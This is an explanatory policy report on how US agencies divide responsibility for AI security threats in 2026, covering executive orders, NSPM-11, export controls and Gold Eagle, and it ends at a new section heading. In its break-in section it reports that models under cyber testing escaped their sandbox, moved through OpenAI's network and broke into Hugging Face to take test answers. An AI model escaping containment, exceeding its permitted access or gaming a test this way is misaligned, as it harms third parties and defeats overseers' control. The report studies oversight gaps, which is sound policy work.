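# Which Government Body Should Handle AI Threats to National Security That No Agency Owns

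## Which AI threats have no clear owner in government

The United States divides national security among many departments and agencies. Each has a remit, meaning the subjects and actions that a law or presidential directive assigns to it. The Department of Energy looks after nuclear weapons and the knowledge needed to build them. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates crimes, including computer break-ins. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects military and classified networks. When a threat resembles one the government has met before, it is usually clear which agency is responsible.

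Artificial intelligence fits badly into the way government divides responsibility among agencies. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) can write attack software, answer questions about chemistry and help to build other AI models, so a single model falls within several agencies' remits. Private companies build these models and run the best ones internally before anyone outside sees them. Some of the harm that researchers worry about would come from a system doing something its makers did not want, with no enemy involved. People therefore disagree about whether an existing agency, a White House office or a new body should handle the AI threats that fall between agencies.

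### The lines between agencies

The government divides responsibility partly by type of threat. Nuclear questions go to the Department of Energy because its weapons laboratories have the classified information and the people cleared to handle it.

Another division separates foreign threats from domestic ones. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the intelligence agencies, leads on tracking what other countries do, while the FBI works inside the United States. Law and long-standing practice keep the foreign intelligence agencies away from Americans and American companies, with narrow exceptions. There are good reasons for that, and they still apply to companies that train AI models.

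Agencies also divide responsibility by sector. The Treasury looks after the security of the financial system. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates guidance across 16 critical infrastructure sectors and runs cyber defence for most of the civilian federal government, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 map of the agencies by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

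Agencies also differ in function, which causes a good deal of confusion. A threat assessment is a judgement of who or what could cause harm, how, how likely it is and how soon. A capability evaluation is much narrower, because testers only find out what an AI model can do, for instance whether it can break into a defended network. The result is one input to a threat assessment, but it doesn't show who would use the model that way or whether anyone could stop them.

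Other bodies bring agencies together. A lead agency is formally responsible for organising the government's work on a given threat. A coordinating office, such as the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office of a few dozen people, aligns the work of other agencies without running their operations. An integration centre combines information from many agencies into one assessment, as the National Counterterrorism Center does for terrorism. Once harm is under way, some agency also has to respond. For a computer intrusion, the FBI and CISA usually do this.

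### Three kinds of gap

Saying that "nobody owns" an AI threat can mean three things. The threat may be unowned, meaning that no agency has instructions to assess or manage it as a whole. It may be split, meaning that several agencies each handle a part and none is responsible for the whole. Or it may clearly belong to one agency that lacks the staff, money, access or legal power to do much about it.

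The remedy depends on which of these problems a threat presents. If no agency owns the threat, the president can quickly assign it to one by signing an order. If responsibility is split, someone with enough authority has to bring the work together, likely over the objections of the agencies that share it. If the responsible agency lacks the means to act, it needs money or legal powers, which come mostly from Congress.

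Giving CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, responsibility for another threat might achieve little, because both are short of resources. CISA has lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director when Horizon wrote. CAISI runs on roughly $10 million a year, according to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

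The table below applies this scheme to six threats. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Loss of control means an AI system acting against the intentions of its developers and users in ways they cannot readily stop. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which copies much of the stronger model's ability without anyone taking the model itself. The assignments come mainly from Horizon's map and *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, President Trump's June 2026 directive on AI in the national security agencies. The last column is a judgement, and some entries are arguable.

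| Threat | Agencies that hold a piece | Where each remit stops | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattack | NSA decides which models count as dangerous in cyber terms; CISA defends civilian federal networks; the FBI investigates intrusions; the Treasury coordinates work on software flaws; CAISI tests models | NSA and CAISI see company models by agreement. CISA's binding directives cover civilian federal agencies. The FBI comes in after a break-in | Split; CISA also short of means |
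| CBRN misuse | Energy and its laboratories have nuclear expertise and classified facilities; CAISI tests for biological and other dangers | Testers learn what a model can do. Intelligence agencies follow who wants a weapon. No public directive makes anyone join the two | Split |
| Loss of control | CAISI can test how models behave; NSA, the DNI and the Department of War (formerly Defense) set practices for AI that national security agencies use | CAISI depends on company consent. The other bodies' rules stop at the government's own systems | Unowned |
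| Theft or distillation of models | NSA helps companies protect models; the FBI investigates intrusions; the Commerce Department's export control bureau restricts foreign access | NSA works with "willing" companies. Distillation through ordinary customer accounts may involve no intrusion. Export controls reach only what crosses the border | Split |
| Automated AI research | CAISI's predecessor had instructions to test for it until June 2026 | No agency has a public assignment now | Unowned |
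| Surprise from foreign AI programmes | The DNI leads collection and analysis; CAISI tests foreign models; the State Department shares findings with allies | The DNI's assignment covers foreign technology. CAISI can test a foreign model once it can get hold of it | Has a lead agency; the doubt is about means |

The cyber row lists many agencies because of what happened in 2026. The June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns covered frontier models, which officials designate because of their cyber capabilities. Horizon thinks this focus determined which agencies are now involved, and that a comparable jump in biology would bring in different ones. Nobody has settled which agencies those would be. In mid-2025, when CAISI's future was in doubt, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the testing of CBRN risks could move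 to the Energy and War departments and the intelligence agencies.

Fixing the gap on loss of control would take more than adding a line to a directive. In NSPM-11, Trump requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "steerable, and controllable", but the requirement does not cover a company's model on its own servers. An agency given the job would also have to decide what to look for. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology. They agreed that government lacks its own independent capacity to test AI systems, but disagreed about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered and what form it would take. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, so the respondents' level of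 alarm should be treated with some caution. Their disagreement about warning signs seems less open to that doubt, and it is an obstacle because an agency can't assess a threat without some idea of what evidence would count.

Automated AI research means using AI systems to build better AI systems. The worry is that capabilities would then improve faster than outside testers could keep up. Unusually, the people closest to this threat have asked for government help. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that in late July more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing such work. Any agency that took this on would need access to the companies' internal work, since the research happens there well before a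 release. CNAS estimates that internal models were two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

Of the threats in the table, foreign programmes come closest to having an owner. The DNI's office already covers them in its annual threat assessment. The Cipher Brief reports that the March 2026 edition described China as the most capable competitor and said it aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. But to judge whether a Chinese laboratory has pulled ahead, an analyst has to know where the American laboratories stand, and the companies that hold that information fall outside the DNI's assignment.

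### The October 2024 memorandum

President Biden tried to settle who tests for these threats in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), issued on 24 October 2024. Section 3.3 assigned the work threat by threat.

The Commerce Department, through its AI Safety Institute (now called CAISI), became the developers' main point of contact. It was given the unclassified testing, which covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy". Within 180 days it was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. Besides hacking and weapons, the testers were to check whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour on its own and whether it could automate the development of other models with such capabilities. Those last two capabilities are close to loss of control and automated AI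 research.

Classified work went to other agencies. NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of a model's use in offensive cyber operations. The Department of Energy, through its National Nuclear Security Administration, was responsible for nuclear and radiological risk and had to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. For chemical and biological threats, Energy, Homeland Security and the institute were to write a roadmap for classified tests within 210 days, and Energy was to start a pilot project within 270 days. Any agency that tested a model had to send the institute its results within 30 days.

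There is a sensible case for dividing the tests this way. A serious nuclear evaluation draws on restricted data, and it is far easier to bring the model to the people who may see that data than to move the people. The drawback is that one model poses all of these risks together, while each tester sees only one of them. The 30-day sharing rule was a decent answer to that problem.

Section 3.3's omissions are more revealing than the tasks it assigned. Companies took part voluntarily, "subject to private sector cooperation". If the institute found something alarming, it was to send the finding and any recommendations to the developer, who was free to disregard them. The institute and the Energy Department each owed the president a yearly report on their own test results. The section assigned capability evaluation in some detail but left out threat assessment, giving no agency the task of combining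 those results with intelligence about who might misuse a model. It provided only unclassified testing for autonomy, with no counterpart to the classified testing that NSA and the Energy Department were to build. It also gave no instructions for responding when a model causes harm.

Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance in section 3(f) of NSPM-11, so none of it applies any longer. This ended the presidential deadlines, the yearly reports, the duty to share results, and the only instruction to test for automated AI research. Agencies keep whatever powers they have from statute, and CAISI still tests models under agreements with developers. Trump addressed the new memorandum to fifteen officials, but not to the secretaries of commerce and health, who were both on Biden's list.

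Most of the replacement instead concerns getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly and making sure the systems they use are dependable. It assigns foreign AI to the DNI, and directs NSA's AI Security Center, along with the War and Energy departments and the DNI, to help companies guard their technology against distillation and other attacks. The public text does not mention CBRN misuse. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may fill some of these gaps, though it is awkward for agencies to cooperate based on assignments that most of the government cannot read.

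### One break-in, followed through the agencies

From July to September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that models under test had got out of their testing environments and into real organisations' systems. These disclosures tested the arrangement. The OpenAI case came first and is the best documented.

OpenAI (2026) used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems, and reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for installing software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to move through OpenAI's research network, and reached a machine with internet access. According to OpenAI, they then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test's solutions.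 They used stolen credentials and more such flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers, and took the answers from its production database. One of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Accounts differ on how and when OpenAI learned of the intrusion. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. CNAS concluded from the available evidence that the company did not know until Hugging Face described the intrusion in public, roughly a week later. According to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. These accounts are partly compatible if OpenAI's team found the traces late. Either way, Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion first, and the government learned of it because Hugging Face chose to report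 it.

The report put the case with the FBI, the lead federal agency for investigating cyber intrusions. The bureau declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). It could collect evidence and establish how the attack happened, but it is doubtful that it could bring anyone to court. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who knowingly enter systems without permission, and prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. No employee told the models to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not look to the law as it stands for a charge.

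Others read the law less narrowly. The attorney Elimu Kajunju argued to Johnson that only the first company could plead ignorance, because after several such incidents everybody knows what the models may do. This argument has some merit for later cases but is weaker for OpenAI's, which came to light first. Knowing that models can escape also falls short of knowing about a particular break-in while it is happening. Even if the argument holds, a criminal inquiry is meant to identify a culprit, and how likely the same failure is at four other companies is a separate question that matters for national security.

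**CISA.** CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it could only offer help and advice to Hugging Face, a private firm. It published advice on sandboxes jointly with NSA and CAISI in October, about twelve weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal guidance on the subject and notes that it is voluntary. The three agencies recommended outside monitoring tools, independent auditors and policies for shutting a test down, and warned against relying solely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Earlier that month, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on AI systems for this monitoring. To follow the guidance, the industry would therefore have to give up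 a standard practice, and no agency can require it to do so.

CAISI, the testing centre, has the most relevant skills. (It appears in the October guidance as CAISSI. The last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence", the term Trump had told agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence", as Morales reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).) But its access depends on voluntary agreements, and CNAS found no government oversight of the capabilities of models that companies keep for internal use. The prototype was one of these models, and CAISI had no right to inspect the sandbox beforehand or demand the logs afterwards. OpenAI picked its own investigators and named no federal agency among them in its public updates. It named the security firm CrowdStrike to check what the models had done in the affected networks, and METR and the nonprofit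 Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

**The intelligence agencies** had even less basis for acting. An American company's model had attacked another company from American premises with no foreign involvement, so the DNI's assignment on foreign AI did not apply. NSA's partnerships are for protecting models from outsiders, but here the models were the attackers. NSPM-11 does define "AI incident response", as dealing with "performance degradation or data loss or spillage of AI systems", but the models that broke into Hugging Face suffered no degradation. Even if the definition could be stretched to cover the case, the term appears nowhere else in the public text, which therefore assigns incident response to no agency.

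State incident-reporting laws may have required something of the company, but federal officials mostly learn of such events when a company decides to disclose them, as CNAS points out. Anthropic's experience shows how much depends on the company's diligence. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and reported three break-ins. It later explained that this search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of them. It did not find a fourth break-in, from January, until August, when it was assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic deserves credit for searching and for publishing what it missed. But for about seven months, evidence of a model's intrusion into someone else's systems sat in the company's files, and no federal agency was responsible for finding it.

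No one was required to ask the other developers whether the same thing had happened to them, or to tell the president how likely a worse case was and how soon it might come. Some of this may have happened informally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington in the last week of July and expected to see officials at the White House, the Treasury and Commerce. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), he was also there to press for the quick rollout of the company's latest model, which makes him an imperfect source on its dangers. Johnson reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) that two senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, urged the administration in October to mandate safety standards and independent testing.

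All three gaps appear in this case. Responsibility for the computer intrusion was split between the FBI and CISA. CAISI had the expertise but not the access. No agency owned the loss of control, which is the aspect most likely to recur in a worse form.

### Five questions for any candidate

Several bodies could take on such threats, and some have held comparable ones before. The same five questions apply to each of them.

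1. What may the body examine? The formal subject matters less than the edges. A remit limited to foreign technology, to cyber capabilities or to models on the point of release would each have missed part of the Hugging Face case.

2. What information can it obtain? A body may have a legal right to records, or access by agreement, or only what companies publish. Access by agreement can work well for years and fail at the moment when a company has something to hide. Classified intelligence matters here too, since a centre full of engineers without clearances can evaluate a model and still be unable to judge the threat.

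3. Who must heed it? At one end an agency can stop a release or order a fix. At the other it publishes guidance. In between are bodies whose findings go to the president or oblige another agency to reply, and these may have more influence than their legal powers suggest.

4. What money and staff does it have? Headcount is only a start. People who can test a frontier model are scarce and the companies pay them far more, so it is worth asking whether the body can hire outside the normal pay scales and whether it has the computing power to run its own tests.

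5. How easily can somebody abolish it? NSM-25 lasted about nineteen months, and one sentence in a successor's memorandum ended it. A body that Congress has written into law is harder to close, although an administration can still starve it of staff or leave its top post empty.

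## The United States response to Claude Mythos in 2026

A single AI model prompted several of the assignments in the table of threats, which date from a few weeks in the middle of 2026. Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos, on 7 April. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes the company as saying that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. Anthropic had not set out to build a hacking tool. It kept Mythos from the public and gave a preview to 150 key players in cyber defence, hoping they could fix the flaws before criminals or foreign governments found them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

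Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted that some cyber experts thought the panic was premature. But by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, so officials could not treat the problem as limited to one company.

### April and May: the banks, the turf war and the withdrawn order

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to respond. On the day of the announcement, he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the big banks to the Treasury building to warn them about the model's risks. Many were already in Washington for an industry meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent,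 Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). That month Bessent and Vice President JD Vance also questioned the heads of AI and technology companies about the security of their models, Horizon reports.

NSM-25, the presidential directive then in force, had given the testing of models' cyber abilities to Commerce and NSA, and both still wanted the job. In early May Commerce announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that the White House was meanwhile considering an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, and that Commerce officials resisted. A source quoted in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) called the dispute a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war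 with itself* describes a third faction, aides who sided with the industry, and reports that CAISI's testing announcements disappeared from the website of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The government's relations with Anthropic complicated its response. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's demands, and Anthropic was contesting the label. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was testing Mythos despite the label.

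Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, with technology executives present, but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, who had been the White House's lead adviser on AI, had each spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One source said that Sacks "hated it" and that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

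Officials also disagreed about how fast to move. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported the next day that Bessent had complained in private that a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. The article includes a picture of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised version twelve days later as Executive Order 14409. Section 3 of the White House's published text sets out a four-step procedure for new models.

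1. The Treasury, NSA and CISA build a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult the White House chief of staff, the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and, through NIST, the Commerce Department.

2. The director of NSA decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. Officials share the assessment with the developer "as appropriate", so a company may never see it.

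3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.

4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the model is released to the trusted partners, which can be well before its public release. Breaking Defense describes the period slightly inaccurately as ending at publication. Section 3 closes with a statement that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. The statement was a gesture to the industry, but it also reflected a limit on presidential power. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that a president can't create a licensing system for models without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would have blocked the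 attempt.

The withdrawn draft had allowed up to 90 days. Sacks called the cut to 30 a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying a release. CSIS sees it as a compromise between officials worried about security and others sympathetic to the industry. CNAS's estimate that internal models have a two-month lead over public ones supports Sacks's view. A 90-day review would often have outlasted that lead and delayed the launch, while a 30-day review fits within it. But the shorter review gives testers a third of the time to find out what a model can do, and defenders less time to act on the findings.

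Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that a company can stay out of the programme but can't refuse the designation, which NSA applies through a test the company can neither see nor contest. On the text alone, this looks a little overstated, because a designation doesn't require a developer to do anything, and NSA can hardly test an unreleased model that the developer doesn't share. The objection became stronger ten days later, when Commerce showed what the government might do to a model that worried it.

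### NSPM-11

Trump signed the companion memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June, according to *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The memorandum deals mainly with the government's own use of AI, while the order covers private developers and the security of civilian and government networks. The memorandum's main tasks below come from the White House text, with deadlines calculated from the date of signature.

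| Task | Who has it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Update the rules on autonomous weapons | War | 3 September |
| Write a policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; Office of Management and Budget | 3 September |
| Plan secure computing facilities, including a test range for AI | Science adviser; Office of Management and Budget | 3 September |
| Buy the newest models faster, from several suppliers | War; DNI; heads of intelligence agencies | 3 October |
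| Help willing companies protect their models | War; Energy; DNI; NSA | 3 October |
| Write a joint strategy on AI risk and baseline security | DNI; War; NSA | 3 October |
| Standardise methods for testing AI | NSA; DNI | 3 October |
| Start a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management | 3 October |
| Collect and analyse intelligence on foreign AI | DNI | None |

The joint strategy on AI risk covers how to secure the AI systems that national security agencies themselves run, so it is not the missing threat assessment. Three officials write it, and the science adviser, the budget director, the National Cyber Director and the National Security Adviser review it. None of the seven is responsible for the threat as a whole.

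Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and to make sure that no supplier can switch off a system the military depends on. The background to these instructions is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Agency heads may waive the rule for up to a year at a time for certain reasons, including to test a model. Without this exception, a contract dispute could stop the government from examining one of the most capable models in the country.

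### Export controls and the delay of GPT-5.6

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that the company would need a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Mythos 5 or its publicly accessible version, Fable 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all users, including Americans.

Commerce used an "is informed" notice, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Such a notice is a fast way for the department's export control bureau to tell one company, confidentially and in writing, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The public learned what was in this notice only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

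The legal weak point is whether anyone had exported anything. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable send questions and get answers, and never see the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The export bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could answer that a rival needs only access to copy much of a model by distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the same rules exempt compiled software from this kind of control even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The letter also took a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, and applied it to every foreigner. A company called Legion Legaltech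 sued on 23 June.

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the letter as an unprecedented use of export law by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter also bypassed the procedure that Trump had just created. The benchmark was not due until August, so there may have been no agreed threshold for Fable to cross. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the chaotic ban might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. The Commerce Department, which had only a consulting role in the new procedure, had taken the strongest action of the episode, using a law designed for other purposes.

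Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this and that it had told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman called the arrangement "bad news". On 8 July, the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now licenses models in practice, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

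The Center firmly opposes this administration, and its account of OpenAI's motive is an inference. OpenAI described the request as part of an ongoing engagement. But the sequence of events is hard to dismiss. CSIS had expected the order to make little practical difference because the five main developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, yet within six weeks OpenAI was waiting for federal approval to launch a product. OpenAI's statement named no agency as the source of the request, so outsiders could not tell who had judged the model dangerous or on what evidence. The Center accepts that a president may need the power to halt a model temporarily, but it wants Congress to grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

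### Gold Eagle

The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The launch missed the deadline by twelve days but was still quick for a new federal programme.

AI tools can find software flaws faster than anyone can repair them, and several organisations may be searching the same code at once. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is meant to address both problems. Companies and researchers report flaws through a platform that the White House developed with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The clearinghouse checks the reports, ranks them by urgency and coordinates the repairs. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the government also searches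 for flaws itself with commercial models, including Mythos. The Treasury manages the programme, and CISA and the War Department contribute.

The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws, but gave no figure for how many it had received or fixed. It also said the programme would run on "existing authorities and resources", which means no new money, and CISA has been losing staff. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop that it was too early to know whether AI had changed the threat or only sped it up. He suggested that phishing carried out with AI tools may prove to be no different from earlier phishing. If so, the government could reuse many of its existing channels for sharing warnings. In either case, Gold Eagle repairs weaknesses and does not require the people running it to judge who might attack or how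 soon.

### Why the Treasury took so large a part

Six months before the order, few observers would have predicted the Treasury's role, Horizon writes. CISA and NIST usually lead on serious software flaws, and one industry source told Axios in May that it was unclear what expertise the Treasury had. CSIS raised a similar doubt about the clearinghouse, where the agencies with most of the government's cyber knowledge only advise. (On the benchmark, NSA and CISA are equal partners.)

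The Treasury became involved partly because the threat affected the financial system, which was already within its remit. One of its offices already shares cyber warnings with banks. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that financial institutions had told Bessent that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve systems they use to send each other money. If those systems stopped, the Treasury would face a crisis regardless of who was formally responsible for AI.

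The other reasons Bessent took the lead have more to do with people. In Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), sources describe him as a "sober actor" whom companies trusted, and as more reasonable towards Anthropic than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who openly disdained the company. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive to Bessent's worries and helped to reopen contact with Anthropic. Other candidates to lead were weak or busy. CISA had only an acting director, the National Security Adviser, Marco Rubio, was also secretary of state, and the National Security Council's cyber staff were not central to drafting the order.

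The improvised response was fast, and one could call it a success. A capable official acted the day the threat appeared, and within two months the president had made that official's informal role formal. A new office might well have been slower. But the threat, which had been assigned to no agency, went to the department whose constituents were alarmed first, under a secretary who had the standing to act. Officials there naturally saw the threat in terms of their own work, which was protecting banks and other infrastructure from hackers.

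The arrangement also depends heavily on Bessent himself. On 25 September Trump announced that Bessent would stay at the Treasury and not become "AI czar", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). The Treasury keeps its tasks under the order, but a successor less interested in AI could do very little with them.

### NSA or a civilian evaluator

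The order settled the spring's dispute over jurisdiction largely in favour of NSA, at least on paper. One argument for that choice is that NSA has one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent. Because the agency breaks into foreign networks as part of its work, its staff can tell whether a model has found a new method of attack or one that foreign services already use. They can also build tests from classified material. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the agency not to have early access.

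Himes's reason was that NSA should have "the most capable hacking tools". That is a good reason to let the agency use the models, but a weaker one for having it evaluate them. An agency that exploits software flaws has an interest in leaving some of them unfixed, and a developer might reasonably wonder what the agency would do with flaws its model reveals during a test.

According to Horizon, OpenAI and others in the industry argued for a civilian evaluator, preferably CAISI. Companies have a motive to prefer a tester that can't stop a release, so their support isn't strong evidence. The better argument is that CAISI already has agreements with the developers and tests for biological as well as cyber dangers, whereas NSA's expertise is limited to computer security. A civilian centre can also publish its findings, though that advantage was in doubt by June. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator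 Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

Supporters of NSA can reply that published tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to a particular score. That justifies keeping the test questions secret, but not preventing anyone outside the agency from checking the work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides who meets it. Liu would add assessors from federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers, and leave the final decision with the agencies. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. An extra assessor would take up part of a window of only 30 days. The centres are also less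 independent of the government than of the companies. One on Liu's list, the Software Engineering Institute, helped to build Gold Eagle's reporting platform.

NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations, and Himes wanted Commerce involved as well, so the choice between NSA and Commerce is less stark than the dispute suggested. NSA seems the right body to judge whether a model is dangerous as a hacking tool. But its director is a poor choice as the only official who can designate a model, because other kinds of danger would then not count.

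### Biology and loss of control

A model that gives expert help with a dangerous pathogen but is mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, so NSA would not designate it and the early access arrangements would not apply. CAISI might test it by agreement, and the Energy Department's laboratories have people who could judge the results, but neither Trump's order nor the public part of NSPM-11 requires anyone to bring the two together.

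Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, though Horizon notes that many people doubt it. If it comes, the Treasury's approach will be hard to copy. A company can patch a known software flaw in days, but no comparable fix exists for the human body's vulnerability to a virus. It is also unclear which cabinet secretary would take Bessent's role.

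The order covers loss of control only incidentally. A model able to break out of a test environment and into another company would probably score high on NSA's benchmark. But the worry after the Hugging Face break-in was that models had attacked a target no one had given them, and a benchmark of attack skill can't show whether a model will do that. The access period also counts back from a planned release, and one of the models in that break-in was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI could still have asked for a designation, since the framework covers models under development, but the order would not have required it to.

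Section 4 of the order has a similar gap. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, which assumes that a person intended the break-in. The memorandum tells agencies to support research into keeping AI controllable, but only for the systems they use in their own missions. Neither document mentions AI systems that automate AI research.

More government bodies are now responsible for the cyber threat, but responsibility is still divided among them. Responsibility for CBRN misuse is as divided as it was, and no body is responsible for loss of control or automated AI research.

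### What agencies had carried out by December

Gold Eagle is running, but the status of the benchmark and the voluntary framework is harder to check. The White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August and had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Lawmakers were by then calling the administration's strategy "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found nothing public in September.

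According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent. The question about foreign governments had come up in May, when the draft order still allowed 90 days. It matters to allies that run their own tests.

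The deadlines in NSPM-11 have all passed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether agencies met them, partly because several of the documents go to White House officials for review and the annex is classified. Fable returned, and a later version, Fable 5.2, was publicly available by November.

In September, Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Those subjects are closer to what went wrong at OpenAI than anything in the June order, but the companies are again free to decline.

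## The Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the home

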